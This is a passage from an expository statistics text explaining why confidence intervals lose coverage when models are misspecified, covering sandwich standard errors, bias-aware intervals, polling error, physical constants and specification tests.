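Coverage is worse in regression. Harmon and Hoff simulated a line through the origin with scatter that grew with x, drawing 10,000 samples at each size. With 10 observations, the sandwich interval covered the true slope about 82% of the time. Hoff and Wakefield (2018), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, used an ordinary line and more extreme noise, with a standard deviation proportional to the average outcome. Coverage was about 65% with 10 observations and 93% with 500.

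The number of observations the sandwich needs depends on how the x values are distributed. A household with an income far above the others pulls the line towards itself, so its distance from the line is small and the sandwich underestimates the noise at the point that most influences the line. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a review for applied economists, warns that the problems can be pronounced with 50 observations. They can be just as bad with 50 clusters, such as 50 schools or the 50 American states, if the analyst uses the version of the sandwich that allows for dependence within clusters. The sandwich standard error can also be smaller than the usual one, and for that case the review mentions a rule of thumb of computing both and using the larger.

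Better remedies widen the interval to account for uncertainty in the standard error. The economists Imbens and Kolesár recommend that researchers routinely use an adjustment by Bell and McCaffrey, which corrects the variance and replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from a t distribution. Harmon and Hoff instead avoid the third approximation. They test each candidate value of θ using the scatter around that value rather than around θ̂, and keep the values that pass. In their simulations of a single parameter, this kept coverage close to 95% with 10 or more observations.

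### An interval in the wrong place

Now suppose the standard error is exactly right, but the estimate is centred on the wrong number. Let b be the bias, meaning the distance from the target to the centre of the estimates, and let s be the standard error. The interval contains the target if the estimate falls within 1.96s of it. Since the estimates follow a normal distribution around the target plus b, the probability of this is

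coverage = Φ(1.96 − b/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If b is zero, the formula gives 95%. Otherwise the coverage depends only on the ratio of the bias to the standard error.

Suppose the bakery's scale reads 2 grams too heavy. This error is a tenth of the standard deviation of a single loaf's weight (20 grams), too small for anyone handling the loaves to notice. The table gives the coverage of the bakery's 95% interval for increasing numbers of loaves weighed.

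| Loaves weighed | Standard error | 95% margin | Bias ÷ standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 g | ± 7.8 g | 0.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 2 g | ± 3.9 g | 1 | 83% |
| 400 | 1 g | ± 2.0 g | 2 | 48% |
| 900 | 0.67 g | ± 1.3 g | 3 | 15% |
| 2,500 | 0.4 g | ± 0.8 g | 5 | 0.1% |

With 25 loaves, the bias lowers coverage only slightly, because the margin is nearly four times the scale's error. With 2,500 loaves, the margin is narrower than the error, and almost every interval misses the true mean. The estimate lands closer to the true mean on average as the sample grows, but the interval shrinks towards a value 2 grams too high, so it becomes more likely to miss. These coverage percentages apply to any quantity whose bias is a tenth of a standard deviation. If the bias is half as large, coverage falls to the same levels with four times as many observations.

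The estimate of Armstrong's false scholarship effect was about four standard errors from the true value of zero. If the bias was also about four standard errors, the nominal 95% interval would cover zero about 2% of the time.

Both faults can occur together. If the reported standard error is half the true one, as with the calls, and the bias equals one true standard error, coverage is 47%. Correcting the standard error would raise coverage to 83%, but the bias would still keep it below 95%.

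### Freedman's objection

David Freedman's well-known critique of the sandwich estimator, *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009), centers on this limit. If the model is nearly correct, Freedman argued, the usual standard errors are too, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may give the right variance, but the parameters are "likely to be meaningless", except perhaps as descriptions of the data. The method ignores bias, so its results can mislead.

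The political scientists Gary King and Molly Roberts took a similar view in 2015, calling a difference between the usual and the robust standard errors a "bright red flag" because it shows that one part of the model is wrong and gives readers reason to doubt the rest. They argued that researchers should respecify the model instead of correcting its standard errors. They found robust standard errors in 66% of the regression papers that the *American Political Science Review* published between 2009 and 2012.

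Aronow replied that King and Roberts had treated an assumption nobody made as one that had failed. A researcher who models the average outcome as a straight line, and assumes nothing about the noise, has a model that allows any pattern of scatter. Unequal scatter therefore does not make the model misspecified, and the sandwich is its natural standard error. King and Roberts had reanalysed a study of foreign aid by testing whether its errors were normal and equally spread, and Aronow objected that its author had assumed neither. He agreed with them about models that specify the whole distribution, such as a Poisson model, where a difference between the two standard errors does show misspecification. He also agreed that a researcher should care whether the relationship is curved, but thought she should test for that directly.

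Freedman's dilemma does not cover the electricity company's case. The company's Poisson model is badly wrong, with a variance off by a factor of four, but its parameter is still the average number of calls, which is a meaningful target. Hoff and Wakefield show that this is typical of a large family of standard models, including the normal, Poisson and exponential. In each of these models, the pseudo-true distribution matches the population in the averages used for fitting, whatever the rest of the population's distribution looks like. An analyst who wants one of those averages needs only an interval of the right width, which the sandwich estimator provides.

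The dilemma is much stronger for yes-or-no outcomes, which Freedman named as his chief interest. The probability of a yes-or-no outcome determines its variance. If 30% of people with certain characteristics vote, the variance of a single person's outcome must be 0.3 × 0.7. So if a model for independent yes-or-no outcomes has the right probabilities, it also has the right variances. If its sandwich and usual standard errors disagree in a large sample, its probabilities are wrong, and its parameters may be too.

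When researchers interpret a regression coefficient as a causal effect, the interval is often in the wrong place, which was Freedman's worry. In the tutoring study, the sandwich estimator can correct the interval's width, but it can't remove the bias from unrecorded wealth. Robust standard errors are therefore a good choice almost everywhere, but they are no evidence that the bias is small.

### Bayesian intervals fail in the same ways

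A credible interval comes from the posterior, the distribution of the parameter after seeing the data. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model. In a large sample the likelihood outweighs the prior, and the posterior is approximately normal, centred on θ̂ with variance 1/(nH). This variance does not include J, so the credible interval matches the model's textbook confidence interval and has the same errors.

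Kleijn and van der Vaart gave a general treatment of this in 2012, and Müller studied its consequences for decisions in 2013. As Luo and Ji (2026) summarise in *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates around the pseudo-true value, its spread reflects H alone, and the mismatch between that spread and the sandwich persists as the sample grows. If the electricity company starts with a flat prior and receives 1,600 calls in 100 days, its posterior for the average has a standard deviation of 0.4, half what it should be. If the bakery trusts its faulty scale, its posterior concentrates 2 grams above the true value.

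In Hoff and Wakefield's simulation, with 500 observations and a prior weakly centred on the right answer, the uncorrected 95% credible interval covered the slope 68% of the time.

Luo and Ji simulated a common problem in psychology, estimating the indirect effect of X on Y through a third variable M. They fitted models with normal, equally spread noise to data with occasional extreme values and with noise that grew with the predictors. When the model was right, coverage was between 93% and 97%. When it was wrong, coverage of the credible interval for the indirect effect was 71% with 200 observations and 58% with 1,000, and the figures were similar for a standardised version of the effect. They counted an interval as covering if it contained the average of the estimates over all the simulated data sets, so these losses come from width alone, and any bias would add to them.

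Müller replaces the model's posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre and the sandwich variance. He proved that decisions based on this "artificial posterior" generally lead to smaller losses in large samples. Luo and Ji get a similar correction from the output of a single Bayesian fit. For every observation, they measure how closely its log-likelihood moves with the quantity of interest across the posterior draws. This gives the observation's influence on the answer, and the spread of these influences gives the standard error. The corrected intervals covered the true value between 88% and 94% of the time, close to the results of refitting the model to 100 resampled data sets. Refitting took 2 to 3 seconds per simulated data set, while the correction took less than half a second.

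Hoff and Wakefield go further and treat J as unknown, with its own prior. With 10 observations, this raised coverage from 65% to 87% and almost doubled the average interval width. An informative prior for the slope then brought coverage to 95% with a much narrower interval, but that prior was centred on the true slope, and a prior centred elsewhere could have made things worse. None of these corrections moves the posterior's centre from the pseudo-true value to the target.

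### Physical constants

Researchers know the true value in a simulation but usually not in a real application. Physicists, however, measure some quantities repeatedly, each time with better instruments, so they can check the earlier error bars against the later values.

Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, compared early compiled values of constants such as the speed of light, and their reported uncertainties, with much more accurate values from a later compilation. They measured the share of new values more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old ones. This share should be 2% if the errors are normal and the reported uncertainties are right. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that it was between about 10% and 40%, so nominal 98% intervals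 covered only about 60% to 90% of the later values.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found the same thing on a larger scale by comparing pairs of measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. About 4.6% of pairs should differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty. The share was 22% for seven physical constants, 18% in medical trials, 16% in particle physics, and 35% among laboratories that had measured the same sample without knowing one another's results.

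Differences of more than five units should occur about six times in ten million pairs, but for the constants they occurred in 8% of pairs. Widening every error bar by a modest factor wouldn't fix this, because most pairs agree fairly well and a few disagree enormously. A margin would have to extend 7.2 units instead of 1.96 to contain 95% of the differences between measurements of the constants.

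Henrion and Fischhoff give an example where the cause is clear. In 1912, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air. He had to account for air resistance, and the value he used for the viscosity of air was wrong. His result was off by 0.6%, or three of his reported standard deviations, and the error went undetected for 15 years. The viscosity was part of his model, so the error affected every drop in the same way, and measuring more drops would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

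Youden, a consultant to the US standards bureau, described the general problem in 1961 in *Systematic errors in physical constants*. Laboratories often base the ± on repeated runs under carefully controlled conditions, which show how much the result varies when nothing changes but can't reveal an error that is the same in every run. One of Bailey's comparisons fits this explanation. Among measurements of how long radioactive nuclei last, those with a relative uncertainty above 0.5% disagreed about as much as their error bars implied. For those with smaller uncertainties, the typical disagreement was nearly twice what the error bars implied. We'd expect this pattern if fixed errors stay about the same size while the claimed uncertainty falls, as in the bakery's table.

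Not all the errors came from a wrong model. Bailey attributes the largest disagreement between laboratories, over the radioactivity of a water sample, to an obvious mistake. The largest disagreement among medical trials was over fever after two types of whooping-cough vaccine. Those trials had different populations and recorded different things as minor reactions, so they weren't measuring quite the same thing. Other errors did come from the model. Physicists at the LEP collider in Geneva found that current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing their magnets and therefore their measurement of a particle's mass, an effect nobody had thought to include. Some cases remain unexplained. Six measurements made before 1973 of a parameter describing how differently matter and antimatter behave agreed reasonably well, but more accurate ones since then differ from the average of those six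 by about seven standard deviations. Agreement between laboratories is weak evidence against bias, since they may share the same error.

### Election polls

Polling is one of the few fields where researchers can measure coverage directly, because an election reveals the true value within days. A poll of 800 people usually comes with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, which assumes that the respondents are a simple random sample of the people who will vote. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues tested such margins on 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. For each poll, they compared the Republican share of two-party support with the Republican share of the two-party vote.

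| Race | Typical error if sampling were the only cause | Actual typical error | Average size of shared bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 2.1 points | 73% |
| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 2.3 points | 74% |
| President (by state) | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 1.2 points | 88% |

The "typical error" is the root mean square of the errors, which equals the standard error if there is no bias. The errors average about zero over all the races, so the polls didn't favour one party overall. But within a single race, most polls tended to miss in the same direction. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated this with a model in which each race has a bias common to all its polls, plus variation between polls beyond the sampling error. They also generated artificial polls with no bias but twice the sampling variance. The averages of these polls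 were much closer to the election results than the real averages were, so excess variance alone couldn't explain the errors.

The coverage formula roughly shows how much each fault contributes. In a Senate race with a bias of 2.1 points and a standard error of 2.0, a 95% interval covers the result about 82% of the time. The further drop to 73% comes from races with more than the average bias and from standard errors that are too small. Pollsters weight respondents to make the sample resemble the population, which increases the variance, but many ignore this increase when they calculate the margin of error. For some leading polls, the correct standard error is about 30% larger than the one calculated this way. That understatement alone would reduce coverage to 87%.

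Most of the bias comes from wrongly assuming a random sample of voters. More than 90% of the people pollsters contact don't respond, and supporters of the candidate who is behind may be less willing to answer. Pollsters also have to guess who will vote, and they use similar rules, so an unexpected turnout makes them all wrong together. People may also misreport their intentions. Late changes of mind probably matter less, because the typical error was much the same a month before the election as in the last week.

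Averaging does not remove a bias that polls share. Suppose 25 polls of the same race each have a standard error of 2 points and share a bias of 2 points. Their average has a standard error of 0.4 points but the same 2-point bias, so its coverage is near zero, as in the last row of the bakery's table. In 2016, Donald Trump beat the forecasts by about 2 points, a bias of ordinary size historically, and won nearly all the key swing states. The day before the election, the *New York Times* had put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 85%. Biases in different races in the same state are also positively correlated, at between 0.39 and 0.50, so a surprise in one race makes a surprise in another more likely.

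In research prompted by the polling errors of 2016 and 2020, Tierney and Volfovsky (2022) warn in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* that estimates of polling bias depend heavily on how close to the election the polls took place. Some pollsters now use a more sophisticated method, which models opinion within each demographic group and then weights the groups by their size in the population. According to *Survey Statistics* (2026), its margin of error still assumes that the pollster can reach every part of the population, that people who don't respond are like those who do, that the answers are accurate, and that the model is right.

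Bias cancels when two polls are compared to see whether a candidate's support has risen or fallen, provided the bias is the same in both. For estimates of the level of support, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend that pollsters widen their margins to account for historical errors. A Senate poll with a typical error of 3.7 points would then have a margin of about ±7 points instead of ±4.

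## What it costs to allow for a wrong model

Pollsters can look up how far past polls missed and widen their margins to match. Most researchers have no such record, but they can state how wrong the model might be and build an interval that still has 95% coverage if the model is that wrong. This interval is wider than the usual one, and in many problems some of the extra width remains no matter how much data they collect.

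### Enlarging the model

The analyst starts with the model she would otherwise have used and adds distributions until she can defend the claim that it includes the true one. Armstrong calls the result the expanded model. Neyman's condition still applies, but Θ is now this larger set, so the interval must contain the target in at least 95% of samples under every distribution in it. The target must also mean the same thing throughout the expanded model. If the bakery allows for a faulty scale, the target is still the average weight of the loaves, not the average reading.

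Peter Huber expanded the normal distribution in this way in 1964. In his contamination model, each observation comes from

(1 − M) × N(μ, 1) + M × H,

where N(μ, 1) is the normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and H is any distribution at all. With probability M, something goes wrong and the recorded value can be anything. In a survey, for example, some people tick boxes at random. The analyst chooses M, say 5%, and wants to know μ.

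A single absurd value can move the sample mean any distance, so the mean's bias has no limit in this model, but the median's bias is limited. In the worst case, all the bad values lie on the same side of μ, and the median settles x standard deviations from μ, where (1 − M)Φ(x) = 1/2. For M = 5%, x is 0.066, which is 1.3 grams for the bakery's loaves. Huber showed that the median has the smallest worst-case bias in large samples. More data can't remove this bias, because two normal distributions with slightly different means, each mixed with suitable bad values, can produce data with exactly the same distribution. If all the readings are good, the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's, so Huber proposed a compromise that treats observations near the centre as the mean does and limits the influence of those further out.

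Jerome Sacks and Donald Ylvisaker expanded the regression line in 1978. Their approximately linear model is

Y = a + bX + r(X) + noise, with |r(x)| ≤ M(x),

where r is the gap between the line and the true curve, and the analyst chooses the limit M(x). One way to choose it is to limit how sharply the curve bends. If the slope changes by at most c for each unit of x, a line that touches the curve at x₀ misses it by at most (c/2)(x − x₀)² at x. Under the driving-school rule for braking distances, c is 0.02, so a line that touches the curve at 50 kilometres per hour is 1 metre off at 60 and 4 metres off at 70.

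### A margin for bias

Suppose the estimate is normally distributed with standard error s, and its centre differs from the target by an unknown bias of at most B in either direction. In 95% of samples the estimate is within 1.96s of its own centre, and the centre is within B of the target. The interval

estimate ± (B + 1.96s)

therefore contains the target at least 95% of the time.

This interval is wider than it needs to be, because the bias can't be large in both directions at once. If the bias is +B and B is several times s, the estimate is sometimes too high for the interval to reach the target but almost never too low, and coverage is 97.5%. Armstrong and Kolesár (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models*, use a shorter version. The distance from the target to the estimate, divided by s, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean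 somewhere between −B/s and B/s. They find the number cv that the absolute value of N(B/s, 1) stays below 95% of the time, and report

estimate ± cv × s.

The usual bias-aware interval has a margin of cv times s. If the true bias is smaller than B, coverage is above 95%. If B is zero, cv is the standard 1.96. If B equals s, cv is 2.65, and once B is much larger than s, the margin is very nearly B + 1.645s.

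Suppose the bakery's scale comes with a guarantee that its readings are at most 2 grams off on average. That is 0.1 standard deviations of a single loaf's weight, and the table gives the margins in the same unit.

| Loaves weighed | Standard error | Usual 95% margin | B + 1.96s | Shorter bias-aware margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.392 | 0.492 | 0.436 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.296 | 0.265 |
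| 400 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.198 | 0.182 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.139 | 0.133 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.116 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.102 |

With 100 loaves, allowing for the scale's possible error adds about a third to the margin, and the bakery would have to weigh about 290 loaves to get back to the usual 0.196. With 10,000 loaves, the bias-aware margin is nearly six times the usual one, but the usual interval would almost never contain the true mean if the scale were 2 grams off. The bias-aware margin never falls below 0.1, however many loaves the bakery weighs. Starting from 10,000 loaves, weighing 990,000 more would reduce it from 0.116 to 0.102, while a scale accurate to 1 gram would reduce it to 0.066 without any more loaves.

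### Choosing the estimate with the bias in mind

Once the analyst has a limit on the bias, the best estimate may no longer be the one with the smallest standard error. Suppose a laboratory wants the average braking distance at exactly 50 kilometres per hour. It has tested cars at speeds spread evenly around 50, with ten tests for each kilometre per hour, and single tests scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. It averages all the tests within h kilometres per hour of 50, which gives the same estimate as fitting a straight line to them and taking its value at 50. A wider window includes more tests and so reduces the standard error, but it increases the possible bias because the true curve can bend further from the line.

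If the laboratory uses the 0.02 limit on bending, a window of h kilometres per hour on each side gives a bias of at most 0.01h²/3 metres. With a window of 5, the bias is at most 0.08 metres, the standard error is 0.5 metres, and the bias-aware margin is 0.99 metres. A window of 8 reduces the margin to 0.88 metres, which is about the smallest possible, and a window of 20 increases it to 1.74 metres. An analyst who ignored bias would prefer the window of 20, because its usual margin is only 0.49 metres. But the true curve bends exactly as much as the limit allows, so the estimate from that window is 1.33 metres too high on average, and the usual interval would almost never contain the right answer.

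As the laboratory collects more data it can narrow the window, so here the margin does shrink to zero, though more slowly than usual. The allowance for bias is also small if the window is well chosen. For a common version of this method, Armstrong reports that in large samples the analyst can replace 1.96 with 2.18. If she keeps 1.96, coverage is 92.1%.

The same reasoning applies when an estimate combines several sources. In the schooling example, an analyst who trusts the school-leaving age more than distance from college should give the school-leaving age more weight, even if it is the noisier instrument. In a model of the demand for cars, Armstrong and Kolesár reweighted the model's conditions to account for how wrong each might be, which shrank the bias-aware interval by a factor of three or more in some cases.

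### Why the data can't choose the limit

Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proved that in many problems an interval that is valid over the expanded model has to be nearly as wide when the original model is true as when it is false. In those problems, an analyst can't start with a generous limit B, check how well the original model fits, and report a much shorter valid interval if it fits well.

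To see why, suppose the bakery's loaves really average 800 grams and the scale is perfect. The readings would have exactly the same distribution if the loaves averaged 798 grams and the scale read 2 grams heavy. An interval that allows for a 2-gram error must contain 798 in at least 95% of samples in the second case, so it must also do so when the scale is perfect. The same argument works for every value between 798 and 802. On average, then, the interval contains at least 95% of that 4-gram range, so its average width is at least 3.8 grams, even with a perfect scale and a million loaves. The bias-aware interval for a million loaves is 4.07 grams wide, so no method could shorten it by much.

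In most problems the two situations differ but are hard to tell apart. Suppose the true braking curve is a straight line, and compare it with a curve that is the same except for a small dip around 50 kilometres per hour. Only tests near 50 can help distinguish them. Cai and Low (2004), in *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals*, calculate how wide an interval must be in such a case. If there is a dip, a 95% interval for the curve's value at 50 can leave out the lower value in at most 5% of samples. If the dip is so slight that even the best use of the data separates the two curves by only one standard error, any method that keeps to this limit can leave out the lower value in at most 26% of samples when the line really is straight. The interval must therefore include the lower value in at least 74% of samples. It must also include the straight line's value in at least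 95%, so it must stretch from one to the other in at least 69%.

Low's result also implies a limit on how fast intervals can shrink as data are added. An analyst who correctly assumes a straight line needs four times as much data to halve the width. If she instead allows for any curve with a limit on its bending, she needs about 5.7 times as much, and if she limits only the steepness, she needs eight times as much. She needs the extra data even if the true curve is a straight line.

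*Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2015) studies intervals that keep their coverage over the whole expanded model but are as short as possible if the simple model is true. When it is true, these intervals are only about 4% shorter than bias-aware ones if the expanded model limits the steepness of the curve, and about 15% shorter in problems where the width shrinks at the usual rate. These figures apply when the expanded model is convex (it contains every average of two of its members) and symmetric (if it contains a curve, it also contains that curve upside down). Any method that shortens the interval by more than this must have coverage below 95% somewhere in the expanded model. In the paper's simulations, popular methods that let the data choose the window had coverage well below the nominal level, even with the usual corrections for bias.

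Some methods use the data to choose a window, and they come close to the best possible accuracy for both smooth and rough curves. But as Low points out, the analyst may then be unable to tell from the data how accurate her estimate is.

Huber's contamination model has a similar split. If the analyst knows the share of bad observations, the best interval for the centre has a width of the order of 1/√n plus that share, according to *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025). If she doesn't know it, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) shows that a valid interval exists but has to be much wider. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) explains that the interval has to allow for bad observations even if the sample contains none. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) studied a milder kind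 of contamination, in which an unknown share of observations have shifted means but all have the same normal noise. The best estimate is about as accurate as if the share were known, but the interval is wider. If the noise level is also unknown, the width shrinks no faster than n to the power −1/8, so halving it takes at least 256 times as much data.

### When the shape of the curve helps

*On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) shows that an interval can be reliably short for smooth curves and long for rough ones only where a test can tell the two kinds apart, because the interval itself could serve as that test. The analyst can therefore avoid Low's result by assuming that the true curve is not one of the rough curves that are hard to distinguish from smooth ones.

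If the laboratory is willing to assume that braking distance never falls as speed rises, it needs no limit on bending. The average of the tests from 50 to 52 kilometres per hour will, if anything, overestimate the distance at 50, and the average from 48 to 50 will underestimate it. The laboratory can take the upper average plus 1.96 standard errors as the top of the interval, and the lower average minus 1.96 standard errors as the bottom. With the same ten tests per kilometre per hour, this gives a margin of about 3.2 metres. That is much wider than 0.88 metres, because the curve is steep and the laboratory has assumed less about it. If the distance hardly changed with speed, the laboratory could use windows of 40 kilometres per hour and the margin would be about 0.5 metres. The laboratory can use the data to choose the window, with a small correction for having tried several.

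The dip is no longer a problem because a curve that never falls can't have one. If the distance at 50 were unusually low, it would be at least as low at every slower speed, and many tests would show it. The same idea works for a curve that always bends upwards, such as a car's fuel use plotted against its speed. For both kinds of curve, *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) constructs an interval whose average width is within a constant factor of the shortest possible for each individual curve.

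Another way around this is to assume that a curve's roughness at fine scales resembles its roughness at coarser scales, where it can be estimated from the data. Armstrong notes that these "self-similarity" conditions have their own constants, which can't be chosen from the data either.

### With no limits at all

In some problems, dropping every doubtful assumption leaves almost nothing to report. Suppose a pollster contacts 10,000 people, 1,000 answer, and 520 of them support a candidate. The economist Charles Manski studied what we can learn from such data if we assume nothing about the 9,000 who didn't answer. They might all oppose the candidate or all support her, so her support among the people contacted is somewhere between 5.2% and 95.2%. If the pollster assumes that support among those who didn't answer is within 5 points of support among those who did, the bias is at most 4.5 points,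 and the bias-aware margin is about 7 points. The usual margin, which assumes no difference between the two groups, is about 3 points.

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that no useful confidence interval exists for the mean of an unrestricted distribution. This is because a value too rare to appear in the sample can still be large enough to determine the mean.

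A bet that wins €1 with probability 99.9% and loses €999 with probability 0.1% has an average return of zero. A gambler who places 100 such bets has about a 90% chance of winning them all. If she does, the standard deviation of her results is zero, and the usual 95% interval runs from €1 to €1, so it misses the true mean. A larger sample would fix this for this bet, but for any sample size there is another bet, with a rarer and larger loss, that causes the same failure. The bakery's interval also relies on a large sample, and how large it must be depends on the distribution.

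No other way of building the interval avoids the problem. Suppose the bet always pays €1, and compare it with one that pays €1 except for a one-in-100,000 chance of losing €100 million. The second bet returns about −€999 on average, but 99.9% of samples of 100 contain no loss and are identical to samples from the first. A valid 95% interval for the second bet's average return contains −€999 in at least 95% of samples, so the same method must also produce an interval containing −€999 about 95% of the time for the first bet. By changing the size of the rare loss, or turning it into a gain, we can replace −€999 with any other number. An interval that is valid for every distribution therefore contains any given number about 95% of the time.

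The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* give the exact conditions. Every distribution in the class must have a finite mean, every real number must be the mean of some distribution in the class, and mixing two members must give another member. The class of distributions with finite variance meets all three.

A limit on the size of the values breaks the second condition. If the baker assumes only that every loaf weighs between 0 and 2,000 grams, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the mean that is valid for any such distribution and any sample size. For 100 loaves, its margin is 272 grams, compared with the usual 3.9 grams. She could also estimate the median instead of the mean, because a rare huge value barely moves the median. For 100 independent observations from any distribution, the range from the 40th smallest to the 61st smallest contains the median at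 least 96% of the time.

### Is the limit just another assumption?

One objection to bias-aware intervals is that the bias bound B is as unverified as the assumption it replaces. The guarantee fails if the truth lies outside the larger Θ. If the bakery allows for 2 grams of bias and the scale is off by 4 grams, coverage is 74% with 100 loaves and practically zero with 10,000.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. Under a 5% contamination model, one reading in 20 can take any value, but the median's bias is at most 1.3 grams. A scale that adds 2 grams to every reading falls outside that model because it shifts the median by 2 grams, even though the model allows much larger errors in individual readings.

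The usual interval also makes an assumption about B, which is that it equals zero. With 100 loaves and a scale 4 grams off, its coverage is 48%. Even a limit of 2 grams, half what it should be, would give better coverage. An analyst who reports a bias-aware interval also tells readers what limit she assumed. Anyone who thinks 2 grams is too low can recalculate the interval with 5, using the estimate and the standard error.

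In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and Kolesár recommend plotting the interval against the size of the error, or reporting the smallest error at which a finding no longer holds. Suppose the bakery's label promises 790 grams, and 100 loaves average 800. The bias-aware interval reaches down to 790 when B, the limit on the scale's error, is about 6.7 grams. The bakery can report that its loaves meet the promise on average unless the scale reads more than about 6.7 grams too heavy. A customer may find that easier to judge than an interval whose width depends on a limit somebody else chose.

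Armstrong and Kolesár's earlier paper does this for 6,558 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1946 and 1998. It compares districts that Democrats narrowly won with those they narrowly lost, to see whether holding a seat helps a party at the next election. The paper assumes that a straight line misses the true average vote share by at most a number C times the square of the previous winning margin. With C = 0.05, which they consider quite cautious, the line can be up to 5 points off after a 10-point win and 20 points off after a 20-point win. They varied C from 0.0002 to 0.1, and the estimated advantage was between 5.8 and 7.4 points for every value from 0.005 up.

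How convincing this is depends on where the limit comes from. The bakery can check its scale against a standard weight, but there is no such check for the influence of unrecorded wealth on exam scores, so a limit there is a judgement that experts may dispute. Armstrong observes that applied researchers seldom argue for the particular limit their conclusions need. Data can only help set a minimum for the limit. The election results suggest that C is at least about 0.017, but no test could show that 0.05 is large enough.

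## Whether a test can show that the model is right

The election data could show that a value of C was too small, but not that it was large enough. Similarly, a test can show that the model is wrong, but not that it is right. Statisticians have used specification tests, which check whether the data contradict the assumed model class, since Karl Pearson introduced his chi-squared test in 1900. These tests detect some errors well, but a model can pass them and still produce intervals that usually miss the target.

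### How a specification test works

Many models have more implications than the analyst needs to estimate the parameters, and she can check the extra ones against the data. In the schooling example, one instrument would be enough to estimate the effect. If the model is right, all three instruments should give the same estimate apart from sampling error, so the analyst can test whether their estimates differ by more than that. Economists call this an over-identification test.

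Suppose the estimates are again 6%, 8% and 13%, but now have independent sampling errors, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their squared distances from the average still add up to 26, and dividing by the squared standard error, 4, gives a J-statistic of 6.5. If the model is right, J averages 2 and exceeds 5.99 in only 5% of samples, so the test rejects the model. If the standard errors were 3 points, the same estimates would give a J of 2.9, and the test would not reject the model.

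Residual checks look for patterns in what the model leaves unexplained. If an analyst fits a straight line to braking distances at speeds from 0 to 50 kilometres per hour, the distances tend to lie above the line at both ends of the range and below it in the middle. With 200 measurements that scatter by 5 metres, a test for curvature almost always detects this pattern. With 20 measurements, the test misses it more often than not.

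A placebo test applies the method where the true effect should be zero. In the scholarship example, an analyst could look for jumps in earnings at exam scores of 60 or 80, where nothing changes. Armstrong describes a formal version that compares the estimate at the real threshold with estimates at many false ones. The test is valid if the real threshold was equally likely to be at any of those places. But if earnings rise steeply around 70 and are flat elsewhere, the analyst can find no jumps at the false thresholds even though the estimate at 70 is badly biased.

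### A lower limit on the error, but no upper limit

With unlimited data, the three schooling estimates set a minimum on the model's error but no maximum. Whatever the true effect is, the squared errors of the three estimates add up to at least 26, the total if the effect is 9%. But the analyst would see the same three estimates if education had no effect, in which case the errors would be 6, 8 and 13 points and their squares would add up to 269. Armstrong suggests reporting the smallest limit on the error that the data don't reject, together with results for a range of larger limits.

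A model can pass a test even when its remaining error is large enough to matter. Suppose three instruments each give an estimate of the effect of schooling with a standard error of 3 points, so the average of the estimates has a standard error of 1.7. The estimate from the school-leaving age is 5.2 points too high on average, and the other two are unbiased. The average is then 1.7 points too high, a bias of one standard error, and its 95% interval covers the true effect 83% of the time. The over-identification test detects the problem in only 23% of samples. If all three estimates were 1.7 points too high on average, coverage would be just as low, but the test would reject the model only 5% of the time, as often as it rejects a correct model.

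More data makes the test more sensitive, but it also makes the interval narrower. With 100 times as much data, the test would almost certainly detect an error of 5.2 points in one instrument. But the standard errors would be a tenth as large, so an error of 0.52 points would reduce coverage to 83%, and the test would again detect it 23% of the time.

The baker would have this difficulty even if she knew the true average weight of the loaves. Suppose it is 800 grams, she weighs 100 loaves, and the scale reads 2 grams heavy. The standard error is also 2 grams, so the average reading differs significantly from 800 in 17% of samples, or 26% if she tests only for readings that are too high. No test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this error more than 26% of the time. In practice she doesn't know the true average, so she can't detect the error from the readings alone.

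### Models that pass and disagree

*Strong model dependence in statistical analysis* (Copas and Eguchi, 2018) shows how much conclusions can differ between models that pass a test. One example uses a table of heart disease in 1,329 people, divided into four groups from low to high blood pressure. In the third group, 20 of 224 people have heart disease. With no assumption about how risk varies between groups, a 95% interval for that group's risk runs from 6.0% to 13.6%.

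A common model assumes that the logarithm of the odds of disease rises by the same amount from each group to the next. It easily passes a standard test of fit and gives a narrower interval, from 7.7% to 11.9%. Another model assumes that the risk is the same in the three lower groups and higher only in the top one. It also passes, but its interval runs from 4.6% to 7.2%, so the two intervals don't overlap.

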